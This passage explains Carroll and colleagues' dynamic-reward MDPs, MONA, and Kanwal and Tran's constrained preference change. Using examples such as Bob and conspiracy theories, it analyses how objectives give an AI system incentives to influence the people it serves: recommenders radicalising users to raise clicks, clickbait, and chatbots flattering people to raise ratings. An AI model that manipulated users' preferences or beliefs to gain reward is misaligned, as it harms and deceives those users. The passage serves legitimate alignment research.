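where Θ is a set of cognitive states and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can evaluate any action at any time, even one that the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state.

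A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all steps. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. In such a process, the model alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an "influenced" cognitive state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. His two reward functions are:

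| Cognitive state that evaluates the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, whereas Influenced Bob always wants to see it. The best policy for each is the worst for the other, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

The real-time objective scores each step by the cognitive state that Bob is in at that step:

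E[ Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or 100(H − 2) in total. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but influencing Bob earns more over three (100 versus 30), and its advantage grows with H. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning implicitly pursue this objective, because they count clicks as users make them.

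The initial-reward objective replaces θₜ with θ₀, the cognitive state at the start. Over three steps, Bob in his natural state scores doing nothing at 30 and influence at −300, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it keeps him one. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again, even though he would not want it to at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

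Maximising initial reward can also move a person out of the cognitive state it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises Derek's initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his real-time reward there is −10 per step.

To decide whether natural Bob is the better judge, a designer has to know what the states, transitions and rewards represent. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second story that has the same numbers. Diana is tired and on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants nudges even for the times when she is tired. Many people would side with natural Bob and with energised Diana, but the two processes are mathematically identical, so no general rule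 based only on the states, transitions and rewards can side with both.

### Influence and the planning horizon

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive states evolve differently than they would if the system did nothing.

They prove that real-time reward creates such an incentive over long horizons in a simple class of processes with two cognitive states and deterministic transitions, where the person can't return after changing. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, changing the person is optimal for a long enough horizon. For example, suppose an owner has reward function R2 and the agent does one job a day. It can earn 6 a day from B. Alternatively, it can permanently change her reward function to R1, with a one-time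 loss of 20 in reward, and earn 10 a day from A. Both plans earn 30 over five days, and changing her earns more over any longer period.

A shorter horizon can remove this incentive but may create others. For example, clickbait earns a news recommender more immediate reward than good stories do, but it makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A recommender that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it because the loss of trust lowers later rewards.

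*MONA* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that a myopic agent, which maximises an immediate reward and an approval score for its current action, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The two results use different definitions of incentive. In *MONA*, an agent has an incentive to control something only if doing so can raise its objective, so lost trust does not count as an incentive for a system that ignores the future. Carroll and colleagues also count side effects, because the user changes whether or not the system gains from it.

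### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a policy in a DR-MDP. The table shows what each one recommends in the three examples, with Bob starting in his natural state.

| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The cognitive state at that step | Influence | Leave alone | Only at the last step |
| Final reward | The last cognitive state | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News |
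| Initial reward | The first cognitive state | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The cognitive states that would have occurred under inaction | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the policy may not alter how cognitive states evolve | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The current cognitive state, one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
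| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer selects | Depends on selection | Depends on selection | Depends on selection |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Final reward relies on the idea that people judge best in retrospect, but it gives no weight to their earlier objections. Even with a single step, influencing Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive to influence people when they rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, since flattery can raise the rating.

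The natural-shifts reward objective avoids the lock-in of the initial reward objective because its standard can change as the person would have changed without the system. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so a system with this objective still pushes him into poetry. The objective also gives the system no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have formed by themselves.

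The constrained objective rules out all influence by definition. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also rules out most of what a tutor or therapy chatbot is for, and in most of the examples it leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right cognitive state, a choice that the other objectives are meant to avoid. Optimizing it can also push the person out of the privileged state, as happens to Derek if the designer picks his ambitious self.

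Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among these policies, ParetoUD accepts any that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other one is better under some reward function and at least as good under all. It allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. But each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the reward under his natural reward function is 110 lower than with inaction, so only inaction passes. ParetoUD also rules out nudges by Diana's trainer.

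In the three-job example, let inaction mean waiting forever. Steering and then doing A fails the test because it returns −1 under R2. Jobs A, B and C all pass, and none is better than another under both candidate reward functions. ParetoUD therefore prevents the manipulation but doesn't determine which job to choose.

### Putting the reward parameter into the state

One could object that a DR-MDP is just an ordinary MDP with a larger state. If each state is a pair (s, θ), a single reward function can depend on both parts, and standard methods apply.

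Carroll and colleagues reply that the larger state can be interpreted in two ways. Under the first, θₜ should be used to score step t, which is the real-time objective again, with its incentive to influence Bob. The second leaves open which cognitive state should be used to score each step, so it doesn't specify an objective. They agree that the problem reduces to an MDP once someone has chosen an objective. One construction stores the whole history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when the agent receives the score of the complete trajectory. The objection is therefore right that a planner doesn't need new algorithms, but the designer still has to decide how the single reward function should account for changes in Bob.

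Some critics might accept the real-time answer for Bob because, if the numbers are correct, the influenced Bob's pleasure outweighs the natural Bob's dislike. This holds only if the two selves' rewards share a scale. If we divide the influenced Bob's rewards by 100, he still ranks all policies the same way, but influence now yields a reward of −100 at the first step and 1 at each later step, so influencing him is never optimal under the real-time objective. Initial reward and ParetoUD don't require comparing the two selves' rewards.

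Natural Bob could also try to protect himself by increasing the dislike he reports in proportion to the horizon. But influenced Bob could then report a larger liking, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two would keep raising their reports without limit.

### Constraints on preference change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on DR-MDPs. They argue that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not always bad, so a designer should regulate it instead of trying to eliminate it. They criticise ParetoUD as too conservative and claim that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction does always satisfy unambiguous desirability, but it fails ParetoUD whenever another policy is better for some selves and worse for none. In the three-job example, C is better than waiting forever under both candidates. Still, Bob's case shows that it is reasonable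 to worry that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice.

Their own model separates the person's beliefs from their preferences, which a single θ combines. This could resolve some ambiguous cases. If Bob's values are the same and only his beliefs have become false, a designer can score the system by what Bob would want if his beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues also mention. The model also separates the system's actions from the design of the interface, since people, rather than the system, usually control that design.

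The system then maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns inner coherence. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and measure the disagreement D between these layers at each step. The discounted total must stay within a tolerance ε:

Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

where sₜ here includes the person's beliefs. This resembles the cost limit in a constrained MDP, but it applies to the trajectory that actually occurs and not just to the average. Another limit, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person regrets the trajectory when they look back from their final preferences.

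Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch, and the limits would be hard to measure. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a thoroughly converted Bob would look back with approval. If his wants, goals and values all changed together, he could satisfy the coherence limit too. Kanwal and Tran also want limits against manipulation and false beliefs, which would have to provide most of the protection in Bob's case. A designer who relies on them must decide which ways of changing Bob's mind count as manipulation, and can't use his final approval to decide.
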